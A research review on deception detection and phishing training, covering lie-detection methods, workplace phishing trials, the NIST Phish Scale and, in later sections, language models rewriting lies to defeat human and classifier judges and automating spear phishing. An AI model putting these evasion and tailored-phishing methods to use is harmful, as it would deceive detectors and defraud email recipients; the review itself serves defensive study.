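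Explaining this method to liars does not obviously help them. A liar who responds by naming a witness risks having someone call that witness, whereas an honest person can name more witnesses at no risk.

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher tested this in 2014 with 44 liars, who stole an exam on a university campus, and 43 truth tellers, who went about their normal business. Both groups wrote statements claiming they had gone about their normal business. Telling participants that the test looked for checkable details led truth tellers to add more of them than liars did. Among those who were told, truth tellers gave an average of 17.9 checkable details and liars gave 7.0 (d = 1.14).

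Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated the forewarned half of this experiment with 72 people, after registering their methods and predictions in advance. An independent test was overdue, since a review had found that at least one of the three original researchers was an author on all 13 published reports on the method. Truth tellers again gave more checkable details than liars (7.2 compared with 3.8), but d was only 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.98), which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.64, down from 0.79.

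Counting all details, checkable or not, worked better (d = 0.80), as it also did in the 2014 data. The liars in the replication also gave fewer uncheckable details than the truth tellers, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. This looks more like liars saying less about everything than avoiding checkable facts in particular.

The replication did not test whether a warning helps truth tellers more than liars, because everyone in it got the warning. It also shows how hard this is to test in a laboratory, since only 46% of participants thought anyone was likely to check what they wrote. Among those who did (33 people), d was 0.64, but its interval includes zero. A threat that most people don't believe can't deter much, and a real investigator might make a more convincing one.

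Interviewers can also withhold their evidence. In the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, an interviewer who has, for example, camera footage asks about a suspect's movements without mentioning the footage, then compares the answers with it. A liar who knows how the technique works still doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has. *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which liars who knew about the technique admitted more than other liars but less than truth tellers.

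Levine also describes an airport trial in which security agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the mock passengers who were trying to deceive them. Agents trained in an active approach based on the content of people's answers caught about two-thirds.

### Liars who read about complications

Some cues that don't depend on checking what a person says also appear to keep working when liars learn about them. The 2020 study by Vrij, Leal and colleagues used a Model Statement, a recording of someone describing an unrelated event at length, to show interviewees how much detail to give. Truth tellers tend to respond with more complications, which are things that made a situation harder, such as a shortage of seats at breakfast. Liars offer more common knowledge, such as having seen the Mona Lisa at the Louvre, and more excuses for not remembering.

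In the experiment, 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea described either a real trip or one they had invented after up to 20 minutes of research. Before the interview, some read about the Model Statement, some about the three kinds of detail, some about both and some about neither. Complications made up an average of 80% of the three kinds of detail that truth tellers added after hearing the Model Statement, and 64% of those that liars added. Reading about the method did not significantly change that gap.

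This could mean that complications are hard to fake, or that the liars had not learned the cue. Among participants who had read about the three kinds of detail, 66% knew that truth tellers report more complications, compared with 47% of those who had not. Failed learning can therefore be mistaken for failed transfer in liars too, because a cue may seem hard to fake when the liars have barely learned it. Over the whole interview, Vrij and colleagues found no significant difference between informed liars and truth tellers who had read nothing, but they did find one in what people added after the Model Statement.

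Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Using Countermeasures in Interpreter-Absent and Interpreter-Present Interviews*, tried to make it easier for liars to adjust their stories. In their first experiment, with 209 students, the reading material ended with a plain summary of what a convincing story contains. Participants could bring notes, and speaking through an interpreter gave them time to think. The informed liars still did not adjust their stories significantly, and there was no adjustment in a second experiment either.

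In the first experiment, however, liars who had read about the kinds of detail mentioned an average of 4.0 complications, compared with 2.0 for uninformed liars and 6.7 for uninformed truth tellers. Taken at face value, a short piece of reading closed over 40% of the gap between liars and truth tellers. But with only about 23 liars in each group, the difference between informed and uninformed liars could have been due to chance.

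These results are weak evidence that complications withstand coaching better than the CBCA criteria do, because the coaching differed between studies. The heavily coached liars in the 2004 study had rehearsed with someone who pointed out what was missing from their stories, while the liars in the later studies had only something to read, which many of them misunderstood.

### Judging by detail alone

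Detail matters in nearly all of these methods, and Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) propose in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* that judges use it alone. Under their "use the best" rule, a judge ignores cues such as eye contact and nervousness, rates only how richly a statement describes people, places, actions and times, and classifies the less detailed statements as lies.

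Nine studies tested whether people detect lies better by rating only how detailed a statement is. In two that used written alibis, people who judged truthfulness directly classified 50% to 52% of statements correctly, while ratings of detail classified 65% to 67% correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.71. Detail also worked with interview transcripts in German, and with judges who knew that the aim was to catch liars. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people and applied a fixed cut-off on the spot, correctly classifying 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars. Rating how much people looked away hardly worked, so the benefit did not come just from concentrating on a single cue.

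The last two studies compared detail alone with a set of four cues that included detail. Judges who used detail alone were more accurate both times, at 59% against 54% and 66% against 59%. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Judges who used detail with an explicit cut-off were right 67% of the time, and judges who used four cues were right 64.2% of the time. Without the explicit cut-off, judges who used only detail were right 62.4% of the time, slightly less often than those who used four cues. Detail seems to be a useful cue, but the case for ignoring all the others is much weaker.

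A rule with one cue also gives an adversary only one thing to fix. None of the nine studies was designed to test liars who knew the rule, and Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that liars with more at stake may add details to their stories.

### Stories rewritten for a particular judge

A language model can do the enriching. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, used a collection of stories about personal events. Some people had written about something that happened to them in the past six months, while others had read a short summary of such an event and written about it as if it were their own. The researchers kept 243 true and 262 false stories for testing and used another 4,542 to train two classifiers: a fine-tuned language model and a bag-of-words model, which considers only which words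 and short phrases a story contains.

In the first of two studies, the language model GPT-4-turbo rewrote the false stories to make them seem truthful to people, once with guidance from deception research and once without. The true stories stayed the same. Then 981 people judged ten stories each, some rating truthfulness and others rating only detail.

On the original stories, the AUROC was 0.51 for people who rated truthfulness and 0.58 for people who rated detail. The figure for detail is well below the 0.71 from the alibi studies. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the true stories may have lost detail over the months, and that the liars may have written more realistic stories because they worked from summaries of real events. After rewriting without guidance, the AUROC was 0.56 for detail and 0.43 for truthfulness, which means that people who rated truthfulness now found the lies slightly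 more believable than the truths.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that rewriting made the detail rule ineffective, since its users no longer did significantly better than chance. But 0.56 is hardly different from 0.58, and the two-by-two design leads to another conclusion. Compared with rating truthfulness, rating detail was worth 0.07 on the original stories and 0.13 on the rewritten ones. The advantage of the rule survived, because rewriting did more damage to the people who weren't using it. (For the guided rewrites, the published averages and AUROCs point in opposite directions, so it is hard to say what happened.)

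These rewrites were aimed at people and mostly had little effect on the classifiers. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 78% to 71% without guidance and to 77% with it. The bag-of-words model's accuracy stayed at 64% or 65% throughout.

In the second study, a newer model, GPT-4o, rewrote each false story twice, once for human judges who would be looking for detail and once for the bag-of-words model. For the second version, GPT-4o had information about how that classifier worked and how it had scored the original story. Another 302 people judged the results by rating detail. The table gives the AUROC for each combination, and the figures for the original stories come from the first study.

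| Judge | Original stories | Rewritten for people | Rewritten for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rating detail | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Bag-of-words model | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Each judge's accuracy fell to chance on the stories rewritten for it and stayed about the same on the others. The classifier was 51% accurate on the stories rewritten for it and 63% accurate on those rewritten for people. The rewritten stories still contained the same lies. Another 244 people compared them with the summaries the liars had worked from and found them as realistic as the unedited lies.

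This result is stronger than the first study's because the same judges did significantly better on one set of rewrites than on the other. But it doesn't show how much of the rule's advantage survived a targeted attack, because nobody in the second study rated truthfulness directly.

The rewriting also left length as a clue. The stories rewritten for people averaged 242 words, compared with 360 for the true ones. Trusting longer stories would have given an AUROC of roughly 0.7, better than either judge achieved on those rewrites. The difference in length was smaller before the rewriting, so the attack strengthened this cue while removing another. A liar could easily fix this, but only if they knew that length was being used as a cue.

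In other ways, the experiment probably understates the threat. GPT-4o made one attempt at each version, without any feedback from the judges, and stronger models are now available. But nobody told the judges that a language model had rewritten some of the stories, and a warning might have helped. The second study also did not test an attack on the fine-tuned classifier, which was the best judge in the first study.

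### Combining judges who look for different things

Since a rewrite that fooled one judge did not fool the other, it is tempting to use both. Suppose that someone puts the people's ratings and the classifier's scores on a common scale and averages them. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the two judges' errors are independent, the AUROC of the average is

Φ((z₁ + z₂)/√2)

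where z₁ and z₂ are the two judges' AUROCs after conversion with z. For the original stories this gives about 0.67, no better than the classifier alone. It gives 0.61 for the stories rewritten for people and 0.56 for those rewritten for the classifier. Averaging therefore improves the worst case, which is 0.50 for people alone and 0.48 for the classifier alone. An organisation that doesn't know which judge a liar has prepared for might accept that bargain, although 0.56 is still poor.

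Flagging every story that either judge marks as false would be harder to justify, because the bag-of-words model already flagged more than half of the true stories and a second judge would add more false alarms.

Both arrangements also depend on the liar preparing for only one judge. Kleinberg and colleagues did not test statements rewritten to fool both judges at once. Adding detail and changing a few telling words are compatible, so a language model could probably do both in the same draft.

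With a better pair of judges, fooling the first would make it harder to fool the second. If a liar adds details to satisfy a reader, an investigator has more to check. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues cite the verifiability approach as an example of a method that can withstand informed liars. But a language model can invent a named witness or a card payment as easily as any other detail, so the investigator has to check such details, for example by calling the witness, because only counting them would favor the liar.

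## What simulated phishing does for employees

Trials of phishing training are much larger than the experiments with liars, and they take place at work, where people don't know which emails are tests. Most test embedded phishing training, and their results range from halving the number of people who fall for phishing to slightly increasing it.

### How embedded training works

The organisation, often with help from a specialist company, writes an email that imitates a phishing attack and contains a link it can track. It sets its own filters to let the email through, then sends it to staff without warning. An employee who clicks the link sees a web page that reveals the email was a test and explains how to recognise the next one. Some programmes show the page only to people who go on to enter a password. Employees who ignore the email see no lesson. A few weeks later, the organisation repeats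 the exercise with a different lure, the story used to get people to click.

The lessons mostly teach people to spot cues. Proofpoint, which sells this training, has a standard page that lists four tips: look for spelling and grammar errors, notice an unusual tone, hover over links to see where they lead, and verify the link with a reputable source. Only the last tip would work against an email with nothing visibly wrong, and it belongs with the verification training covered in the next section.

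### The UC San Diego Health trial

The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed results for 19,789 employees over eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. Each employee received one email a month, drawn from ten lures.

The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. When people in the control group clicked a link, they got an ordinary error page that did not mention phishing. The other four groups got a lesson, either a static page or an interactive exercise with questions. Half of the lessons were generic, and the other half used the email the employee had just fallen for. The customised static page highlighted the warning signs in that email, and the customised exercise asked whether each sign was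 there. Both covered five signs: an unusual sender, a request to do something risky such as clicking a link, threats or urgency, a generic greeting, and spelling or grammar errors.

Employees failed a test if they clicked the link. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups with lessons than in the control group. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that the odds of failing were 9.5% lower with training (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The table gives failure rates for six of the lures, with the four lesson groups averaged.

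| Lure | Control group | Lesson groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook account suspended | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Speeding ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Marking the warning signs in the employee's own email made no visible difference. Averaged over all ten lures, the failure rate was 12.2% with the generic static page and 12.0% with the customised one. With the interactive exercises, it was 11.9% for the generic version and 12.1% for the customised one.

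The choice of lure affected failure rates far more than the training did. Across all groups, failure rates ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook email to 30.8% for the vacation policy email. An organisation that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December could report a 94% fall in clicks even if its employees had learned nothing.

The average effect is small partly because most employees had not seen a lesson when a new test arrived. The share who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. If it rose steadily, about 30% of employees had already clicked by the time a typical later email reached them. If training helped only those people, it lowered their failure rate by nearly 6 percentage points. That would be a useful effect for them, but the average reduction across the organisation was still only 1.7 points. Some of the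 effect may also have come from employees learning that they had failed a test, which the control group never found out.

Employees also had to take a separate online security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people who had taken it recently did better than those who had taken it many months earlier. Since everyone had to take the course, the trial can't show how people would do without it.

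### Who finishes a lesson

Employees finished only 24% of the lessons, even though finishing only required clicking a button at the end. Depending on the type of lesson, between 37% and 51% of visits to the lesson page lasted zero seconds, and the median visit lasted 10 seconds at most. Employees finished 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so they do not seem to have grown tired of the exercise.

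Among employees given interactive lessons, those who had finished at least one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had not. Finishing a static lesson made no significant difference, but each additional one an employee finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

Employees chose whether to finish the lessons, so neither figure isolates the lessons' effect. People who answer every question on a page they could close may already be more careful with email. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people should also finish static lessons, yet finishing those did not predict better results. This is some evidence in favour of the interactive exercise. But reaching the end of a static page takes a few seconds, while finishing the exercise takes effort. Employees finished 32.6% of the generic static lessons and only 15.6% of the generic interactive ones, so the two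 formats may select different people.

Selection could make static lessons look harmful. An employee has to fail three tests to finish three lessons, so people who have finished many are unusually prone to clicking. The analysis adjusts for the number of earlier failures, but that number is only a rough measure of how easily someone falls for phishing. Ho and colleagues point out that the same problem should affect interactive lessons, where finishing several did not predict more failures. But the carefulness of people who finish interactive lessons could offset their tendency to click.

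### A trial in which lessons went with more clicks

An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), had results less favorable to training. It followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Employees in one randomly chosen half who did something dangerous, such as entering a password, saw a page that pointed out the cues they had missed in that email. Employees in the other half saw no lesson.

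The half with lessons clicked 3,593 times and the half without clicked 3,087 times. The half with lessons also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 compared with 2,155, or about 4.6% and 3.7% of the emails sent. That difference of roughly one percentage point is almost as large as the benefit at UC San Diego Health, but here the group with lessons did worse.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, and it did not test whether those who felt safe clicked more.

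The same trial also tested warning banners above the simulated emails. A third of the employees saw a short banner saying that the email looked suspicious, a third saw a longer banner that listed the reasons, and a third saw none. The group without banners clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short banner and 1,289 for the long one. Both banners cut clicks by about two-thirds, and listing the reasons added no significant benefit. These results may overstate the banners' effect, because the company put them only on its own test emails and employees could have learned that a banner meant a test. Still, the banners helped far more than training given after an earlier mistake.

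### Reminders without a lesson

The lesson page may help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. The later trial in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* tried to separate the effect of the reminder from that of the content. It covered 4,554 employees of a Swiss company, who received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks in 2021.

Some employees who entered their password saw a lesson page. Others got an email the next morning saying that they had failed a test and that another failure would mean mandatory training. A third group got both, and the control group never learned that they had failed. The table covers employees who fell for at least one test, 127 to 151 per group.

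| | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The lesson page did significantly better than nothing, but mostly because ten people in the control group fell for all three emails, compared with one in the lesson group. Adding the page to the warning email changed very little. In interviews with 25 employees, almost all of those who had seen the page said they hadn't read it. The few who had read it said they already knew the rules, although they had fallen for all three emails.

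This is good evidence that the content contributed little, but weaker evidence that a bare reminder would be enough. The warning email also contained a threat, and the company sent a copy to the employee's manager. No group in the trial got a neutral reminder.

These results also cannot show whether employees got better at telling phishing from legitimate emails, because the trials at the Swiss company and at UC San Diego Health did not include matching legitimate emails.

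The trial also tested mandatory lessons for people who failed again after receiving the warning. These people did no better than similar people in the control group, but the comparison included only about 20 people with lessons and at most 40 without, so it could easily have missed a large benefit.

The reminder explanation may help reconcile the two trials by Lain and colleagues. In the trial that found a benefit, the next test came within weeks, whereas the trial that found harm spread eight tests over 15 months, giving any extra alertness more time to fade. But fading alone could at most erase the benefit, so it would not explain why people who received lessons clicked more than people who didn't.

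### Large gains in the laboratory

Early laboratory results were far more encouraging. *PhishGuru* (Kumaraguru, 2009), a doctoral thesis on one of the first embedded training systems, describes two experiments in which people played an office worker and dealt with his email.

The first study had 30 participants, all with little technical knowledge. Ten received security notices like those online shops send customers, ten saw a lesson with text and pictures, and ten saw a comic strip about how phishing works. Everyone in the comic group clicked a link in the first phishing email, but only three did in the last. In the notices group, nine clicked in the first email and nine in the last. The text-and-pictures lesson, which conveyed the same information as the comic, reduced the number only from eight to seven.

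The second experiment tested 56 people right after the lesson and again about a week later. People who saw the comic after falling for a simulated email handled 18% of phishing emails correctly before the lesson, 68% immediately afterwards and 64% a week later. Another group received the same comic as an ordinary email, without falling for anything first, and handled only 14% correctly immediately afterwards and 7% a week later.

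Unlike the workplace trials, this experiment included legitimate emails with links, and training did not make people avoid them. People had therefore become better at telling phishing from legitimate email, not just more suspicious of email in general. Kumaraguru also reports that people trained in real-world experiments retained what they had learned after 28 days.

But the laboratory study tested people only on emails similar to the one in the lesson. People learned from a fake Amazon email about their account details and then faced, for example, a fake PayPal email about reactivating an account. Kumaraguru calls this near transfer. An attacker who knew what the training comic taught would presumably have tried a different approach.

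### A year of falling failure rates

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent favourable result from 20 European companies with the same owner. The study tracked over 1,300 employees and 13,000 simulated phishing emails for a year. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

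The study had no untrained control group, so the fall could have other causes. The companies used 31 lures, whose failure rates ranged from 0% to 36%, and sent different lures at different times. Failures reached their lowest point in August, when many employees were on holiday. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, so the timing of hiring also affected the trend. Tóth and colleagues acknowledge these workforce changes and randomly assigned people to groups, but every group got the training.

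They also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, and take this as evidence that the feedback worked. Chance alone would produce a similar figure. Each person received about ten emails, and 5.1% of all emails led to a failure. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of failing on each email and nobody learned anything, 59% of people would never fail and 32% would fail exactly once, so 78% of those who failed at all would fail only once.

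The mandatory course may still have helped. Employees had to finish it, unlike the optional pages in the other trials, and people may learn more from a lesson they have to finish. A control group at even a few of the 20 companies would have made the course's effect much clearer.

### What falling for a test does to the next one

Many organisations have years of records from simulated phishing but no control group. In *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) developed a way to learn from such records, using 17 campaigns that reached 19,341 employees of an American university between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson page. They asked whether clicking and then seeing the lesson made the same person more or less likely to click the next time.

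People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Differences in how prone people are to clicking would produce this pattern even if clicks and lessons had no effect on anyone. Suppose a tenth of the staff click on 40% of phishing emails and the rest click on 7%, regardless of what they clicked on before. Many of those who click on any given email will come from the first group. People who clicked on one email will then click on the next 19.8% of the time, and people who did not will click 9.2% of the time, almost the same as in the real records.

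Hydari and colleagues made two statistical adjustments for this. One estimates how much of the repeated clicking comes from lasting differences between people. The other weights each record by how well a person's history predicted the click, because earlier clicks and lessons affect both who clicks now and who clicks later. With the first adjustment alone, they estimated that a click and its lesson raised the chance of the next click by 1.4 percentage points. With both, the estimate was 7.1 points. They treat these figures as plausible bounds on the true effect, but it could lie outside them if either adjustment missed something.

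Even the lower figure gives no evidence that the lesson prevented the next click. It doesn't show that the lesson did harm either, because everyone who clicked got it, so there were no clickers without the lesson to compare them with. If clicking by itself makes people more careless, the lesson may have reduced that effect. Clickers also became 0.8 points more likely to report the next email.

Hydari and colleagues recorded which of five persuasion tactics each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to the university's own affairs. Under the larger estimate, clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points if the two had no tactics in common, and by 11.1 points if they used exactly the same ones. People therefore did worst when the same tactics came back, which is when they should have done best if they had learned to spot those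 tactics but couldn't apply the lesson to others. It seems more likely that the lesson never taught them to spot the tactics, though people may also have lasting weaknesses for particular tactics that the adjustments miss.

People who saw lesson pages that marked the cues in the phishing email were slightly more likely to click again. Those who saw pages that explained the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited, or that urged them to report suspicious mail, were less likely to. The university did not choose the pages at random, and the emotional explanations followed only emails that played on curiosity, so the effect of the lesson is hard to separate from the effect of the lure. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were also more likely to click again than people who left within 10. Hydari and colleagues think that a friendly page with no consequences may teach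 people that clicking is safe, but the people who stayed to read may also have differed from the others to begin with.

### Why the laboratory and the workplace disagree

In Kumaraguru's second experiment, people who saw the comic after a mistake spent an average of 97 seconds on it. At UC San Diego Health, the median visit to a lesson lasted between zero and 10 seconds. Kumaraguru also excluded participants who had not viewed the lesson, whereas Ho and colleagues counted everyone in the groups assigned one. Both results can therefore be right, because the laboratory experiment measured the effect of reading a lesson and the workplace study measured the effect of an employer making one available.

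The participants also differed in how much they already knew about phishing. Kumaraguru recruited people for the second experiment who did not know what phishing was, while employees at UC San Diego Health took a security course every year and those at the Swiss company got a yearly refresher. A lesson can teach much more to someone who has never heard of phishing than to someone who already knows the tips. In interviews, employees at the Swiss company blamed their mistakes on the number of emails and the pressure of work, not a lack of knowledge, which fits this explanation.

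People probably also pay more attention because they are in an experiment. A participant playing Bobby Smith has nothing else to do, and several of the emails in each batch are phishing. At work, a simulated phishing email may arrive once a month among hundreds of legitimate messages, while the employee is trying to finish something else.

The laboratory experiments were small, with 10 people per group in the first and 14 in the second. Chance can't easily explain gains as large as the ones they found, but the exact size of those gains is uncertain. PhishGuru was being developed into a commercial product when Kumaraguru wrote the thesis.

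### Why these trials cannot measure transfer

None of these trials compared phishing emails that contained the taught cues with versions that had those cues removed. The lures at UC San Diego Health varied in how convincing they were, but they were not designed to differ only in their red flags. Ratings of how hard each email was to detect, which the next section discusses, would have allowed a rough comparison. Every lure also contained a link to click, which the customised lessons listed as a warning sign, so every lure kept at least one taught cue. Links are a poor warning sign, though, because legitimate emails are full of them.

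The 1.7-point result therefore lends little support to the sceptical argument about red flags, especially since most people left the lesson too soon to have read much of it.

An effect this small would also make it very hard for the two-by-two design to show whether training stops working when the red flags are removed. Suppose training lowers the failure rate from 13.8% to 12.1% on emails with red flags, roughly as it did at UC San Diego Health, and has no effect on emails without them. If each person received one email, a trial would need about 12,600 people in each of the four cells, or about 50,000 employees, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

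## Phishing emails without the usual red flags, and training people to verify

To find out whether training still helps when red flags are scarce, researchers need to measure how many red flags each test email contains. The best-known measure is the Phish Scale, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed to help security managers explain why click rates vary between phishing emails.

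### The NIST Phish Scale

A rater first counts every instance of a cue in the email. Steves and colleagues, who proposed the scale in 2019, sort cues into five types: errors such as bad grammar, technical indicators such as a misleading link, visual signs such as an outdated logo, language such as a generic greeting, and common tactics such as an offer that is too good to be true. The rater then judges "premise alignment", or how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. A fake unpaid invoice, for example, fits an accounts department much better than a research laboratory. The cue count and premise alignment are combined to rate how hard the email is to detect.

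| | Story fits badly | Story fits moderately | Story fits well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

In an earlier study that followed phishing exercises at one workplace for four and a half years, an email's story had more influence than its cues. People who handled invoices paid attention to what made a fake one convincing and largely ignored the rest, while people whose jobs didn't involve invoices tended to notice what was odd about it. Someone can therefore learn a list of red flags well and still miss them in an email that looks like today's work, even if the attacker has removed none of them.

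A weakness of the scale is that it counts all cues equally. A spelling mistake and an impersonation of the boss each add one to the count, so each makes the email rate as easier to detect, even though attackers impersonate the boss because it works. Steves and colleagues expect that a later version will need to weight the cues.

Errors should be the first cues to disappear under the removal rule described earlier. Fitting a story to the recipient's job used to take more work than removing errors, because somebody had to find out what the job was.

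### Training against easy and hard lures

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) combined the Phish Scale with a randomised trial of training at an American financial technology company. Of the 12,511 employees, 6,023 watched short videos about phishing and took a quiz, and 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample emails. The other 462 got no training until the trial ended. Everyone received one simulated phishing email in the three months after the training period. Unlike the embedded training at UC San Diego Health, this training was mandatory, and the trained groups included only people who had finished it.

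The table gives the click rate for all employees, followed by the difference between each trained group and the untrained one in percentage points.

| Lure | All employees | Videos only | Videos and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7.0% | +4.5 | +3.9 |
| Medium | 8.7% | +7.3 | +5.5 |
| Hard | 15.0% | −5.2 | −5.2 |

Taken at face value, training made people click more on easy lures and less on hard ones. If the sceptical argument about red flags were right, training should have helped most with easy lures, because they contain plenty of the cues people had learned to spot. Rozema and Davis treat the pattern as marginal rather than as a finding, although a pattern this strong would arise by chance only 1.4% of the time if training worked equally well at every level of difficulty.

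This result is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the untrained group was small. If these employees received the same mix of lures as everyone else, only about eight of them clicked on an easy or medium lure, so a few different decisions would have changed the result. Second, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.2-point benefit on hard lures runs from a benefit of about 11 points to a harm of 1.

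The other is that the "hard" lures did not have fewer cues. On the scale, a hard lure should have few cues and a story that fits well, but in Rozema and Davis's published ratings, the hard lures averaged 15.4 cues and the easy ones 14.9. The hard lures' stories also fitted slightly worse. One lure, "Vulnerabilities", had 18 cues, more than any other, and the lowest possible rating for fit. Those ratings put it in the scale's easiest category, but it was labelled hard in the trial. No lure had fewer than 13 cues, so the trial did not test what happens when the cues are gone.

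The difficulty labels still predicted clicks, so the raters must have noticed something besides the number of cues. The company's security staff started from the training vendor's ratings and discussed each email until they agreed on a label. The emails they rated hard included a performance review and a change to a healthcare form, which most people would want to open. An experienced person's overall impression may be a better guide to difficulty than a count of cues.

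Overall, trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained employees 9.8%, a difference that was not significant. But with only 462 untrained people, the confidence interval runs from a benefit of about 2 points to a harm of about 3.5. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health, so the paper's title is too strong.

### Do some kinds of cue warn people better than others?

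A better way to study cues is to vary them deliberately, and NIST has since done this with the retailer Walmart. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, tested 26 cues of the five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Of these, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a survey completed by nearly 3,000 people suggest that clicking did not differ between the types of cue.

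If that holds up, a lesson about spelling mistakes would have no obvious advantage over a lesson about suspicious links, at least with people as they are now. But the result could mean either that each type of cue warns people roughly equally well or that people barely notice any of them. Finding out which is true would require a comparison with emails that contain no cues.

Moderate differences between the five types could also have gone undetected in the survey data. If the respondents were spread evenly over the types and clicked about as often as everyone else, a comparison of any two types would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is large compared with a click rate of 7%. Even if the types are equal on average, individual cues within a type may differ.

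### What AI-written phishing does to the cues

Language models affect both factors the Phish Scale uses to rate how hard a phishing email is to detect. They write without the old mistakes, and they can look up the recipient and tailor the story to that person's work.

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 101 people recruited around universities. A control group got ordinary phishing emails, and 12% clicked. The other three groups got emails based on public information about each recipient. The click rate was 54% when human experts wrote these emails, 54% when AI did the whole job, from research to writing, and 56% when a person helped the AI.

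With only about 25 people in each group, AI and expert emails could differ considerably in effectiveness despite their matching results. The confidence interval for the difference extends about 28 percentage points in each direction. The evidence that AI emails outperformed ordinary ones is much stronger, with a gap of 42 points and a lower confidence limit of about 19. Since the experts' emails did just as well as the AI ones, the gap probably came from tailoring each email to its recipient, not from anything peculiar to machine writing. AI reduced the labour this takes. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, so the half of the scale that used to be expensive for attackers is becoming cheap.

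The 54% click rate doesn't predict how often people would click in an ordinary office. Participants had signed up to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails, so they were expecting unfamiliar messages about their interests. The researchers also knew each person's institution and field from the sign-up form, which made it easier to find the right person online. On the other hand, the models they used date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. The experiment didn't compare trained people with untrained people, so it doesn't show whether training on red flags would have helped.

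A phishing email without the usual mistakes may look no more suspicious than a legitimate one. In a survey reported in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), 70 people judged emails that were not addressed to them. They rated AI-written phishing 2.75 out of 5 for suspiciousness, compared with 3.11 for legitimate emails and 4.44 for real phishing.

### What recipients still find suspicious

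People have more information to judge an email by when it is about their own job. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers about their jobs, then showed each of them about eight AI-written phishing emails based on the answers. The participants knew all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was, chose what they would do with it, and explained what made the best and worst examples more or less believable.

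More personal detail made the emails somewhat more convincing. When an email mentioned only the person's workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When the AI also had the person's name, job, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. But when participants explained their ratings, some features still counted heavily against an email.

| What people mentioned | Made the email more believable | Made it more suspicious |
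|---|---|---|
| Arriving by email at all | 4 | 58 |
| The requested action | 38 | 123 |
| The sender | 61 | 84 |
| Writing style | 152 | 174 |
| Urgency | 43 | 39 |
| Fit with the person's work | 220 | 109 |

The strongest objection was that a real request would have come another way, such as by phone or Microsoft Teams. Far more people mentioned the requested action, and about three-quarters of those mentions were negative, especially when the sender wanted a password or a sensitive document. Wrong details also revealed that emails were fake. For example, one participant who does not write lesson plans was asked to bring them.

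Urgency, a standard red flag, misled readers about as often as it helped them spot phishing. Some readers took a deadline as a sign that the message was real. This fits the earlier suggestion that attackers may prefer to keep urgent wording.

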